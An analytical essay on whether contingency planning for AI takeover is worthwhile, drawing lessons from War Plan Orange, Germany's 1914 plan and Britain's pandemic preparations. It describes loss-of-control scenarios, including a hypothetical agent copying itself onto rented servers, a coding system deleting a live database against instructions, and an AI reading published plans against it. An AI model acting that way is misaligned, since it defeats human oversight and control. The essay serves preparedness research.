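# The value of contingency planning for AI takeover scenarios

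## What planning for an AI takeover means, and how to judge its worth

Contingency planning for AI takeover means deciding in advance what people would do if advanced AI systems escaped human control or took power. The field is small and young. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, took its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese government released a National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour,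 have also published proposals for preparing. But no AI takeover has happened yet, so planners may prepare for the wrong event, and whether the work is worthwhile is an open question.

### Takeover and loss of control

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain power over humanity's future that people cannot take back. It is the most extreme form of loss of control, a broader term for any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Loss of control can range from an hour-long incident at one company to a permanent, worldwide condition.

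Official definitions differ on where the range begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared two developed through long expert consultations. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, people have lost control when they can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, set a higher bar by requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In one real incident, a coding system wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. That arguably counts as loss of control under the EU definition, but it does not count under the report's, because people could easily take charge of the system again.

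Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 edition's definition, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition clearly includes disasters from which people could recover at great cost, which the earlier wording left unclear.

Gruetzemacher bases his framework on that "either/or". If recovery is possible but costly, people need a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and rebuilding. But no response plan helps if recovery is impossible, so all the useful work in that case comes earlier. Strictly speaking, then, a contingency plan for AI takeover is a plan for the stages before the takeover becomes irreversible. Nobody knows how long those stages would last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* forecasts a gradual onset, which would give a plan time to work, but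 a sudden onset might not.

Stix and colleagues classify failures by size of harm. They call small, easily contained failures "deviation", grave but containable ones "bounded" loss of control, and the most severe and permanent ones, such as human extinction, "strict" loss of control. To see which of these the literature covers, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. Even the lowest estimate is about twenty times the $1.4 billion threshold they use for a national-level event, which comes from a US government risk assessment. The 12 scenarios therefore include none of the minor failures that already occur.

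Stix and colleagues used a single cost estimate for both the severity of a scenario and its persistence, so their data cannot distinguish a severe but brief disaster from a mild but permanent one. They also left human disempowerment out of scope, so their data include no cost estimate for a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless, which Gruetzemacher counts among the unrecoverable outcomes.

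### Four activities that pass for one another

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers in three countries. Four kinds of preparation could be relevant, and people often call all four "planning".

A scenario describes a course of events that might happen, not necessarily the most likely one. For example, it would explain how an AI agent got the money for servers and why nobody noticed. Stix and colleagues counted a passage as a scenario only if it narrated in detail the events leading to the outcome, or argued in detail how an AI system could bring it about. Such detail helps readers find weak points in the chain of events, but it also makes them more prone to the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story to be more probable than a less detailed one that it implies.

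A contingency plan settles in advance who does what if a specified event occurs. For an AI takeover, it would name the official who calls the server companies, the law that lets her order a shutdown, and the person who takes over if she can't be reached. Reading a vivid scenario can make people feel prepared even though nobody has been assigned a task yet.

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and talk through their response as a scenario unfolds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants formed a mock Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a government response. Tabletop exercises mostly show how people behave, including whether they believe the first reports, what they ask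 for, and where they get stuck.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once a system crosses a stated threshold. The developer of the runaway agent might have promised, months earlier, to withhold any model that could copy itself in tests. The value of such a promise depends on how well its threshold is defined. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks shared no consistent approach to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

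### Eisenhower's distinction

The best-known remark about planning for emergencies is President Dwight Eisenhower's: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He said it on 14 November 1957 to a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of civilians ready to take government posts in a national emergency, and explained that he had heard it long before in the Army. This wording is from the Eisenhower Library. The version in which plans are "useless" and planning is "indispensable" comes from Richard Nixon's 1962 book *Six Crises*, according to the quotation site WIST (2010).

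In the passage that Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) reproduces, Eisenhower argued that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned for it. The first step is then to discard the plans and start again. But people who have not been planning cannot start intelligently, he argued, because they have not kept themselves "steeped in the character of the problem".

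He illustrated this with a story about the Army's staff college at Leavenworth. Before the United States entered the First World War, students there worked through problems on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, in France. Reformers thought it silly to train on ground where they believed the Army would never fight, so they switched to maps of Leavenworth and of Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

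Eisenhower's story supports his moral less well than he suggested. It shows how badly the reformers guessed, but the old maps covered the ground where the Army later fought, so the specific content of that preparation would have been useful. His definition of an emergency as unexpected is also too broad. A hurricane is an emergency, and people on a hurricane coast know fairly well what one does. Emergencies differ in how much of their course anyone can foresee, and an AI takeover is presumably among the least foreseeable, where Eisenhower's argument is strongest.

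The remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything makes two empirical claims, and evidence could count against either. If an organisation follows an existing plan more or less as written and does well, then plans are not worthless. If people who spent years planning do no better when the crisis comes than people who did not, then planning is far from everything. The planners might even do worse, because they spent those years absorbed in the wrong problem.

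The second half of Eisenhower's remark, that planning is everything, may become impossible to refute, because defenders of any failed plan can reply that the planning still helped. That reply is credible only if someone can identify a particular decision, skill or piece of equipment that would have been missing without the planning. It also depends on the planners still being in their posts. Once they have left, their successors have only the document, which Eisenhower called worthless.

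### Two ways to pay

Planning for an AI takeover can be useful if a takeover happens and people use the plan, but even an unused plan can be useful if the analysis behind it changes a decision today. This second benefit depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a preparation and being able to use it. For example, an official can order a power cut to a data centre in a minute, but only if somebody installed the switch years before.

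According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of its researchers' work is that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it arrives. Gruetzemacher gives examples with long lead times: cryptographic locks in the hardware of autonomous machines, physical controls that only people can operate for shutting down energy infrastructure, and food and medicine supplies that would hold up while networks or power were off. He adds that officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they expect society to get through it. This is a plausible guess about behaviour under pressure, and if it is right, preparing now can also make someone more likely to use the plan later.

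But waiting also has value, because people who wait learn more about the threat. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded from the uncertainty about AI scenarios that government should be nimble, with well-informed policymakers and a speedy response (CNAS 2025). Responding quickly works well when countermeasures take little time to prepare, but a shutdown switch has to be built beforehand. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

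The disagreement is hard to resolve because experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them, a condition known as deep uncertainty. Two ideas from other fields ease the problem somewhat. A no-regret measure helps in many futures and does little harm in the rest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and if he is right, backup systems will be worth having even without a takeover. In capability-based planning, planners ask what an organisation must be able to do across many scenarios, instead of preparing for the most likely one.

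### A rough sum

The value of a plan that people use in the event depends on six quantities:

*Expected value = (chance of the event × chance the plan fits × chance people use it × loss averted) − cost − expected harm from misdirection*

"Fit" is the probability that the event, if it happens, is similar enough to what the planners prepared for that the plan can help. "Use" is the probability that people then find the plan, trust it and act on it in time. The loss averted is only the damage that the plan prevents. Misdirection covers the ways a plan can make matters worse. Officials may guard against the threat in the plan and miss the real one, or shut down a network because of a false alarm. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where alarms over minor failures teach people to dismiss the whole subject.

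Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the event is 1%, the fit 20%, the chance of use 50% and the loss averted $1 trillion. The expected benefit is then 1% × 20% × 50% × $1 trillion = $1 billion, far more than the plan's cost of $20 million. If the fit is only 1%, the benefit falls to $50 million, which still covers the cost. But if the plan also carries $60 million of expected harm from misdirection (say, a 6% chance of doing $1 billion of damage), it has a net expected loss of $30 million.

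| Net value, invented numbers | No harm from misdirection | $60 million expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of 20% | +$980 million | +$920 million |
| Fit of 1% | +$30 million | −$30 million |

With the harm included, the plan breaks even at a fit of 1.6%. Nobody can tell a fit of 1% from one of 5% for an event with no precedent, so we may be unable to tell whether the plan's net value is positive.

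The value placed on the loss can instead bias the estimate in a plan's favor. At $550 trillion, the top of the range in Stix and colleagues' data, even a 1% fit yields $27.5 billion, enough to justify almost any plan. That is a reason to doubt the calculation before spending money on the strength of it. Using the full figure assumes that a plan prevents extinction outright whenever it fits and people use it. The same figure would also justify every other measure against extinction, including research on making AI systems safe in the first place, so a plan must be compared with what the planners would otherwise have done. Gruetzemacher observes that existing work deals almost exclusively with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and prevention. The first efforts at response planning may therefore achieve a lot for the money spent, though neglect alone does not show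 that they would.

The same formula applies to preparations with long lead times, but with different values. A shutdown switch that already exists may help in many kinds of incident, which raises the fit, and officials need less time to use it. A no-regret measure has an added benefit even if the event never happens.

The sum is more useful for identifying what to find out than for calculating a value. It leads to four questions that apply to naval war plans and pandemic plans as well as to rogue AI scenarios. Did the plan fit the event that came? Did anyone use it? What did it change before the event? What harm did it do? The list omits the probability of the event because a single case cannot reveal it; a war that broke out may have been likely or unlikely. For most plans about AI, the first two questions have no answer yet, so the other two matter more.

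## War Plan Orange: thirty-five years of planning for war with Japan

War Plan Orange was the United States' plan for a war with Japan. American officers began work on it in 1906 and kept revising it almost until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Many records of their tests survive, so historians can compare what the planners expected with what happened. Orange probably makes planning look more useful than it usually is, since few plans have received so much time and talent.

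### The plan and its authors

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and Japan showed its strength at sea by defeating Russia in 1905. In October 1906 the San Francisco school board ordered Japanese pupils into a segregated school, and the resulting diplomatic quarrel gave American naval officers a reason to work out how they would fight Japan. Their main difficulty was distance. Manila lies 4,767 nautical miles from Honolulu, and Japanese forces could reach the Philippines long before an American fleet.

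Planners gave each country a colour. Japan was Orange, Britain was Red and the United States was Blue. Hoffman's *America Adapting* reports that the Joint Board, a committee of senior Army and Navy officers, approved more than a dozen colour plans, but that the Navy always concentrated on Orange. The war was to have three phases. The fleet would rush to the western Pacific and seize island bases, then defeat the Japanese fleet in a great gun battle, then blockade Japan until its economy failed.

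After the First World War, the Navy's War Plans Division did most of the naval drafting. Its officers had all studied at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where they had already fought the war as a game. The Army and Navy approved their first joint version in 1924. It centred on an early dash to Manila Bay, and they revised it several times, for the last time in 1938. Officers argued throughout about how fast to advance. Edward Miller, who wrote the standard history of the plan, called the two camps "thrusters" and "cautionaries". Thrusters wanted the battle fleet to sail for the Philippines at once, while cautionaries wanted to advance in stages and build bases on the way.

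Two international settlements made the dash harder. After the First World War, Japan received a League of Nations mandate over the Marshall and Caroline Islands and most of the Marianas, which lie across the direct route. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines, so an American battleship torpedoed on the way would have no dock for repairs when it arrived.

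### The games at Newport

*The Blue Sword* (Vlahos, 1980) describes how the College tested the plan. A strategic game began on charts, where two teams separated by screens wrote orders and plotted their ships' courses on tracing paper. Umpires combined the tracks on a master plot to see who had found whom. Once the fleets met, the players moved to a tiled floor and fought with lead models less than an inch long, in three-minute moves. Working out the battleships' gunfire for one move took 45 calculations. The class of 1932 spent 304 of 326 days on games.

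The games were training, but *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that they also served as the Navy's laboratory and made an enormous, perhaps decisive, contribution to the fleet that won the war. Umpires used results from annual exercises at sea to correct the rules, and the exercises tested ideas from the games. A game could also include ships and aircraft that nobody had built yet.

Hoffman counts 136 strategic and operational games, 127 of them against Japan, and gives Japan's share as 97 percent. But 127 of 136 is 93 percent, as Vlahos, Hoffman's source, has it. Even 93 percent looks too high, because it leaves only nine games against anyone else. The list in Vlahos's appendix has five strategic problems against Britain for the class of December 1920 alone, and at least one a year against Britain or Germany from 1930 to 1941. By a rough tally of that list, Japan's share is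 nearer 85 percent, though the result depends on how one treats duplicate entries and problems that combine strategy with tactics.

Japan was by far the most common opponent in the strategic games, however they are counted. The tactical games were more evenly divided, with 52 of 106 against Britain and 49 against Japan. Vlahos explains that officers saw the Royal Navy as the toughest opponent and therefore the best practice for a great fleet battle.

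### The game of 1933

By 1933, analysts at the Naval War College in Newport had studied the war games played since 1927 and found that the American fleet suffered tremendous damage in the dash across the Pacific. One possible explanation was that slow supply ships had held the whole formation to 11 knots or less, making it an easy target for submarines. For Operations Problem IV, the last and largest game of the year, the staff therefore assumed supply ships that could sustain 14 knots and left the slower ones to follow in later convoys.

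The Naval War College's *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933), Captain Wilbur Van Auken's analysis from that December, records the result. The staff had also helped the American side by assuming that the entire Navy was ready and assembled in Hawaii, although Van Auken thought no more than half of it would be available for such an expedition. Rear Admiral Ernest King, who would lead the US Navy through most of the Second World War, commanded the American fleet. His own plan did not suit the game, so he agreed to play one the staff wanted to investigate, in which the fleet would sail non-stop, passing south of the Japanese-held islands and refuelling at sea.

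For a week, the game went well for the American fleet. It left Hawaii on 30 November in the game's calendar, Japanese submarines lost contact with it by nightfall, and it turned south the next afternoon. The Japanese commander was convinced the Americans would take a northern route, and his submarines did not find them until 8 December. Japanese cruisers and destroyers then launched two massed torpedo attacks at night. The first failed because the Americans changed course, and it ended in a fight between cruisers. The second, on the night of 14–15 December, reached the fleet.

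Over the two nights, the American side lost the carrier *Ranger* and more than 30 destroyers. Three battleships sank or slowed to under 10 knots, and 12 heavy cruisers sank or suffered serious damage. The supply ships survived only by luck. The Japanese side lost the use of 14 cruisers and nearly three-quarters of its destroyers.

Vlahos describes a damaged American fleet struggling toward the Philippines while the Japanese battleships waited, rested and undamaged. Van Auken judged the Japanese equally weakened, and each commander thought his own fleet was stronger. Van Auken worried more about what would come after the battle. The Americans were over 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor, and ships with underwater damage would probably never get home, while Japan could repair its ships in its own yards. The American supply position was bad even without another battle.

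Most of the generous assumptions favoured the dash, so its failure counts for more than it would in a neutral test. The Americans had their whole navy, faster supply ships and a week's head start, but they still took about as much damage as in earlier years. The rules clearly favoured Japan in one respect, by letting its commander communicate accurately with forces 4,000 miles away. Van Auken thought that without this, the American fleet would quite probably have reached the western Pacific undisturbed.

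Van Auken also doubted that the United States would ever attempt the expedition, because the public would not support a war with such a high chance of early failure. This objection was political, so a faster expedition would not have resolved it.

### From a dash to a staircase

The Naval War College gave up the dash only gradually. *Analyses and comment upon Operation Problem III and Tactical Problem III* (1934) shows the next class starting roughly where the last had stopped, with the damaged fleet at Dumanquilas, a bay in the southern Philippines. The base had very limited facilities, and the players had to bring in three convoys through the Indian Ocean.

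By 1935, according to Vlahos, the American players were advancing through the Japanese-held islands and building a base at Truk, in the Carolines. In one 1938 game they were to take Eniwetok, then Ponape, then Truk, and in another they went on to Yap and Peleliu. The services changed the joint war plan in the same direction in 1935, adding the capture of bases in the Marshalls and Carolines.

To advance by stages, the fleet needed supplies and repair facilities that could move with it. A 1929 war game already scheduled 470 supply and support vessels. Officers who reviewed the 1933 game urged routine refuelling of large warships at sea, six years before the Navy authorised trials. During the war the Navy stationed repair ships and floating dry docks in Pacific lagoons, so damaged ships no longer had to cross half the ocean to reach a yard.

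Friedman gives the 1933 game much of the credit. He writes that it is not at all clear that the Navy and Marines would have developed the specialised ships and techniques for landing on defended islands without it. This seems too strong. In 1921 a Marine officer, Earl Ellis, had written a detailed plan for seizing islands in Micronesia, and the 1929 game included designs for armoured landing craft and a landing by four divisions on Luzon under air cover. The 1933 game more likely strengthened officers who already distrusted the dash.

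Those officers benefited from access to the Navy's leaders. Until 1934 the College belonged to the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and William Pratt, a former president of the College, held that post for most of 1930–34. Soon after he retired, the Navy moved the College into its school system, and the war gamers lost most of their influence. Friedman argues that they had already won the larger debate by then. Students kept graduating, and when the United States entered the war, all but one of its admirals had attended the College.

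### What the games taught about carriers

Friedman's best evidence that planning paid off before the war concerns aircraft carriers. In a game for the class of 1925, two large American carriers faced six smaller British ones, with about the same number of aircraft on each side. The Americans lost both their flight decks, while the British lost four and could still fly from the other two. Players repeatedly found that a few bombs could put a carrier out of action without sinking it, and at first they assumed only a shipyard could repair the deck.

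The Navy responded by building light flight decks that crews could repair quickly. The Japanese and British did not, and Friedman thinks this was because neither expected a long air and sea campaign. He believes that without the light decks, the United States would have had no working carriers in the Pacific at vital periods in 1942 and 1943. The games also showed that aircraft losses would be very high, so before the war the Navy set up programmes to train enough pilots. Both preparations took too long to be improvised after Pearl Harbor.

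Some lessons looked worse over time. The 1925 result suggested that the number of carriers mattered more than their size, so the College recommended building many small ones. In 1927 the Navy's General Board proposed five carriers of 13,800 tons instead of three of 23,000. The Navy built one, the real *Ranger*, which spent most of the war in the Atlantic, and then went back to larger ships.

Friedman supports his general claim by comparing the American navy with the British and Japanese navies, neither of which developed both massed carriers and large-scale assault landings despite having equally able officers. The comparison is suggestive, but three navies are a small sample. The United States also had more industry than Japan and a wider ocean to cross than Britain, and Japanese officers played war games too.

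### What the planners missed

Even the College's war gamers did not expect carriers to replace battleships. A quarter of the 1935 rules dealt with aircraft and less than 9 percent with gunfire, but the aircraft mainly scouted for the battleships, protected them and directed their fire. As late as 1939–40, the Navy still favoured battleships over carriers in its building programme. Japanese aircraft then crippled the battleships at Pearl Harbor, and American commanders had to rely on their remaining carriers.

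The planning for submarines was a worse failure. Planners always meant to end the war with a blockade, and they expected submarines to help. But Hoffman finds only five Newport games that used submarines materially, and in those they scouted for the battleships. (Van Auken's analysis praises submarines for their contacts and attrition attacks in 1933, so this count may be too low.) Friedman agrees on the main point and calls the lack of any large submarine campaign against Japanese trade the one gap in the games. He attributes it to the planners' assumption that Britain and other powerful neutrals would be watching, while Hoffman attributes it to their devotion to the decisive fleet battle, which they had learned from the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan.

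Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare, which allowed its submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Its crews had not trained for this. Exercises had taught captains to stay deep and hide from aircraft, and a generation of sailors had never heard a live torpedo explode. The Navy did not learn that its torpedoes ran at least 11 feet too deep until a test in June 1942, nearly seven months into the war. It relieved more than 30 percent of its submarine captains that year. The planners had chosen the right way to end the war, but they had neglected the submarines, which went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

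The Navy also prepared for a decisive battle between the two lines of battleships, but it never happened. Vlahos writes that the real campaign had every component of the great war games except this battle. Japan's main fleet escaped at Midway in 1942 and again, in his view, at the Philippine Sea and Leyte Gulf in 1944, although Leyte ended its power to threaten the Americans. Hoffman thinks the games assumed a decisive battle. Vlahos finds instead that officers rehearsed it mainly against Britain, and that the tactical games against Japan mostly involved smaller forces fighting at night or in narrow waters, which would make the games more realistic than the theory.

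They also missed the political setting. Nobody at Newport imagined that a war in Europe would suddenly leave the British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost defenceless. Even before Japan attacked, the government had shelved the offensive that the Navy had rehearsed for decades, because American policy by 1941 was to defeat Germany first and stay on the defensive in the Pacific.

### Was nothing a surprise?

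On 10 October 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told students at the Naval War College in Newport that officers had gamed the war with Japan there so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". In the version most writers quote, he made one exception, the kamikaze attacks near the end. He had studied there himself and was speaking to its students, so he may have given the games too much credit.

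A Hoover Institution essay calls the remark part of a myth that the College won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well. According to the essay, Navy leaders often overlooked or dismissed the games, which influenced the war by training a generation of officers who later ran it. Nimitz could still be partly right about what the players foresaw. Taken literally, though, his claim is hard to believe, given the faulty torpedoes and a submarine force that had to learn its main task in combat.

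Murray (2014), in *US naval strategy and Japan*, opens with a judgement closer to Nimitz's, that only a few surprises forced wartime leaders to depart from the plan and none compromised its fundamental principles. Hoffman concludes that the fleet was not well suited to the war it got. Both can be right, depending on what counts as the plan. Orange held up well as a strategy of crossing the Pacific by way of captured islands and then blockading Japan, but it was much less reliable as a guide to which weapons would matter and what crews should practise.

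A plan with so many versions can also look more prescient in hindsight than it was. Over three decades officers tried northern, central and southern routes, fast and slow advances, and landings on many different beaches. Vlahos points to a 1929 game that scheduled a landing in the Philippines for October, the month American troops landed there in 1944. Because there were several hundred games, one match like this is weak evidence of foresight. The games also put a major base at Truk, which the real advance bypassed. The repairable flight decks are better evidence, because the Navy paid for them before anyone knew how the war would go.

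So Orange gives some support to Eisenhower's remark about plans and planning, though its broad strategy was far from worthless.

### Germany's timetable in 1914

Germany's war plan of 1914 is the strongest counter-example. German officers expected to fight France and Russia together, and they planned to march rapidly through Belgium and beat France before Russia could assemble its army. The plan depended on railway schedules worked out years ahead. In 1913 the General Staff stopped updating its alternative plan for sending most of the army east. On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, as Germany was mobilising, its ambassador in London suggested in a telegram that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that he could not improvise the movement of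 a million men. Late that evening another message showed there was no British offer, and the advance west went ahead.

On the usual reading, which A. J. P. Taylor put most sharply in *War by Timetable* (1969), Germany's war plan took the decision away from the politicians. A quarrel with Russia meant an attack on France, and the route through neutral Belgium helped bring Britain into the war. If this reading is right, the plan caused harm from misdirection on the largest scale, and a plan can be dangerous because it is detailed and well rehearsed, since the people responsible have nothing else ready when the situation changes.

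Some historians doubt that the timetable determined events. The Kaiser did order a halt at the Luxembourg border that evening, and the head of the railway section, Wilhelm Groener, later claimed that the trains could have gone east. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that political leaders on all sides understood that mobilisation probably meant war and accepted the risk. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted the war or were at least willing to have it. Terence Zuber even denies that the plan of Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, was ever a real war plan. These doubts weaken the claim that the plan caused the war, but the army still had no current plan to give the Kaiser when he asked for a different war. American officers avoided that position partly because they kept losing to each other in war games at Newport and had to try other routes.

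### Four things the military planners had

Orange's planners had a named opponent, a permanent staff with authority, repeated tests and secrecy. People planning for an AI takeover have these advantages only in part, and may do better to find substitutes for some of them than to copy what Orange had.

The American officers knew whom they would fight. In the 1933 war game, they could give the Japanese side its actual fleet, including 61 submarines and 70 destroyers. People preparing for an AI takeover do not know which system to expect, who will have built it, what it will be able to do, or whether people will help it. But much of what lasted in Plan Orange concerned distance and supply more than Japanese intentions. An AI system also depends on physical things, such as chips, electricity and network connections, which planners can study now.

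Naming the enemy also did some harm. Vlahos finds that a 1915 lecture described the Japanese as deceitful, ruthless and arrogant, and that Newport lectures and reports repeated nearly the same list up to 1939. He argues that such images helped officers accept the war as inevitable a generation before it began. Planners who settle early on a picture of a hostile AI could similarly overlook a failure that involves no hostility.

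AI planners have no full equivalent of a permanent staff with authority. The War Plans Division worked for the officers who would give the orders, while many of the proposals for AI come from think tanks and independent researchers, who have no authority over cloud companies. Developers have authority over their own systems but little over a copy running elsewhere. Newport's loss of influence after 1934 suggests that even good analysts need a permanent position close to decision-makers to influence them.

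Testing is the condition that planners could most easily improve. Newport ran games every year for two decades and could check them against exercises with real ships. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, by comparison, has four published runs. But AI planners can experiment on present-day AI systems, an advantage the Navy did not have with the Japanese fleet. How much this helps depends on whether future systems resemble present ones and behave the same way under test as they do otherwise.

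Secrecy may be the hardest feature of War Plan Orange to reproduce in planning for an AI takeover. The cover of *Blue Orange Study* (1933), by Koch, a captain at the College, is marked "SECRET" and carries an instruction that the pamphlet must not leave the custody of American officers. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of public text, so a system may have read any published plan for opposing it. If it also works inside a company or a ministry, it may be able to read unpublished plans.

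The Navy's secrecy was never complete either. In 1941 a retired captain, W. D. Puleston, published a book that described the American fleet crossing the Pacific at 10 to 15 knots and levelling everything in its path except a stronger fleet. Usually only narrower details, such as the route, must be kept from the enemy. In the 1933 game the Americans got their week of safety because the Japanese commander guessed their route wrong.

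The same distinction is useful for AI. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre can still work when the AI system knows about it, provided that the system cannot reach the switch or persuade someone to leave it alone. A plan to freeze certain accounts at a set hour may fail once the system has read it. Planners can publish measures like the switch, so that outsiders can find their faults, and keep the details of measures like the freeze on paper.

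## Britain's influenza plan and the Covid-19 pandemic

Britain's preparations for a pandemic are a more worrying case than War Plan Orange. The government foresaw a pandemic, ranked it first among civil emergencies, wrote a plan and rehearsed it, and still responded badly when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. In 2019 many people thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. By June 2023 the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19.

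### A plan for coping with deaths

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. It was the only UK-wide pandemic strategy, and nobody updated it before Covid-19.

The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those might die. With the 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean as many as 837,500 deaths. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. They thought a new virus almost certainly could not be contained abroad or on arrival, and they did not count on local measures to buy time. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life and use legal force only as a last resort. As Hallett points out, being well prepared meant being able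 to manage deaths on this scale, with little thought of preventing them.

The national risk assessment, which ranks emergencies by likelihood and impact, had a related gap. Officials described each risk with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", and only two of these scenarios covered infectious disease.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging disease |
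|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The smaller scenario came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–03. The expert committee behind it had called such an outbreak likely but declined to estimate anything beyond that. Officials still built the scenario on SARS alone, and in 2019 they assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak. They had no scenario in which a new disease other than influenza spread as widely as influenza does. The risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked the government for this plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

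Ranking influenza first was reasonable. In Hallett's table of major outbreaks since 1889, influenza caused every respiratory pandemic before Covid-19, except possibly the "Russian flu" of 1889–94, which may have been a coronavirus. Planning for more scenarios would also have cost money, and Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for it.

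Several government departments and witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had made a larger outbreak foreseeable. She is right that officials should have considered the possibility, but the two diseases had together killed about 1,640 people, and they are easier to see as warnings now than they were in 2014.

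### Exercise Cygnus

The government rehearsed the plan in Exercise Cygnus on 18–20 October 2016. Public Health England ran the exercise, and its report, *Annex B*, describes more than 950 participants from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved administrations, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together local emergency services and councils. Most worked from their usual offices by email and telephone, and ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The scenario began in week seven of a "swan flu" pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine that had not yet arrived.

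Public Health England judged the command structure sound, but found the country's plans, policies and capability insufficient for a severe pandemic. One official message in the exercise assured the public that the UK had robust plans in place, but some organisations took part without plans, or with plans so new that nobody had trained on them. Others depended on their staff's fading memories of swine flu. NHS planners proposed to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them.

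Because the exercise started in week seven, when the virus had already spread, the players dealt with overfull hospitals and mortuaries and had no chance to try stopping it. According to Hallett, no exercise in any of the four nations before Covid-19 tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. A smaller exercise in 2016, Alice, had dealt with a MERS outbreak. But nobody at the Department of Health or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn about Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

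### Eight lessons out of 22

Public Health England drew 22 lessons from Cygnus. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* claims that the government accepted all the recommendations and acted on all 22. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that it had completed only eight by June 2020. Both can be true, because the government could have acted on a recommendation without completing it.

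Some of the follow-up to Cygnus did take place. The exercise had left out general practice, for example, so NHS England sponsored Exercise Pica in September 2018 to cover it, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). But most of the work depended on a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the government set up in March 2017. By August, Hammond was warning that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to it. The board's original deadline of early 2018 slipped by a year. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal. It next met on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

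The board had also left out the most important questions. In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed Cygnus and identified three issues: restricting the movement of non-essential workers, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical measures to control transmission. The committee never met again, and Hallett found none of the three issues in the board's work plan. People near the top of government had noticed the gap in the strategy three years before the pandemic, but the officials responsible for the follow-up did not address it.

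Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. This misled him in a harmful way that was easy to miss. He believed that a properly resourced body was dealing with everything, so he had less reason to ask what it had finished.

### What failed to transfer

Ministers effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it to Covid-19. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that officials had improvised the lockdown, with no guidelines for when to start one and no clear idea of what it would achieve. The Treasury had not planned for a lockdown either.

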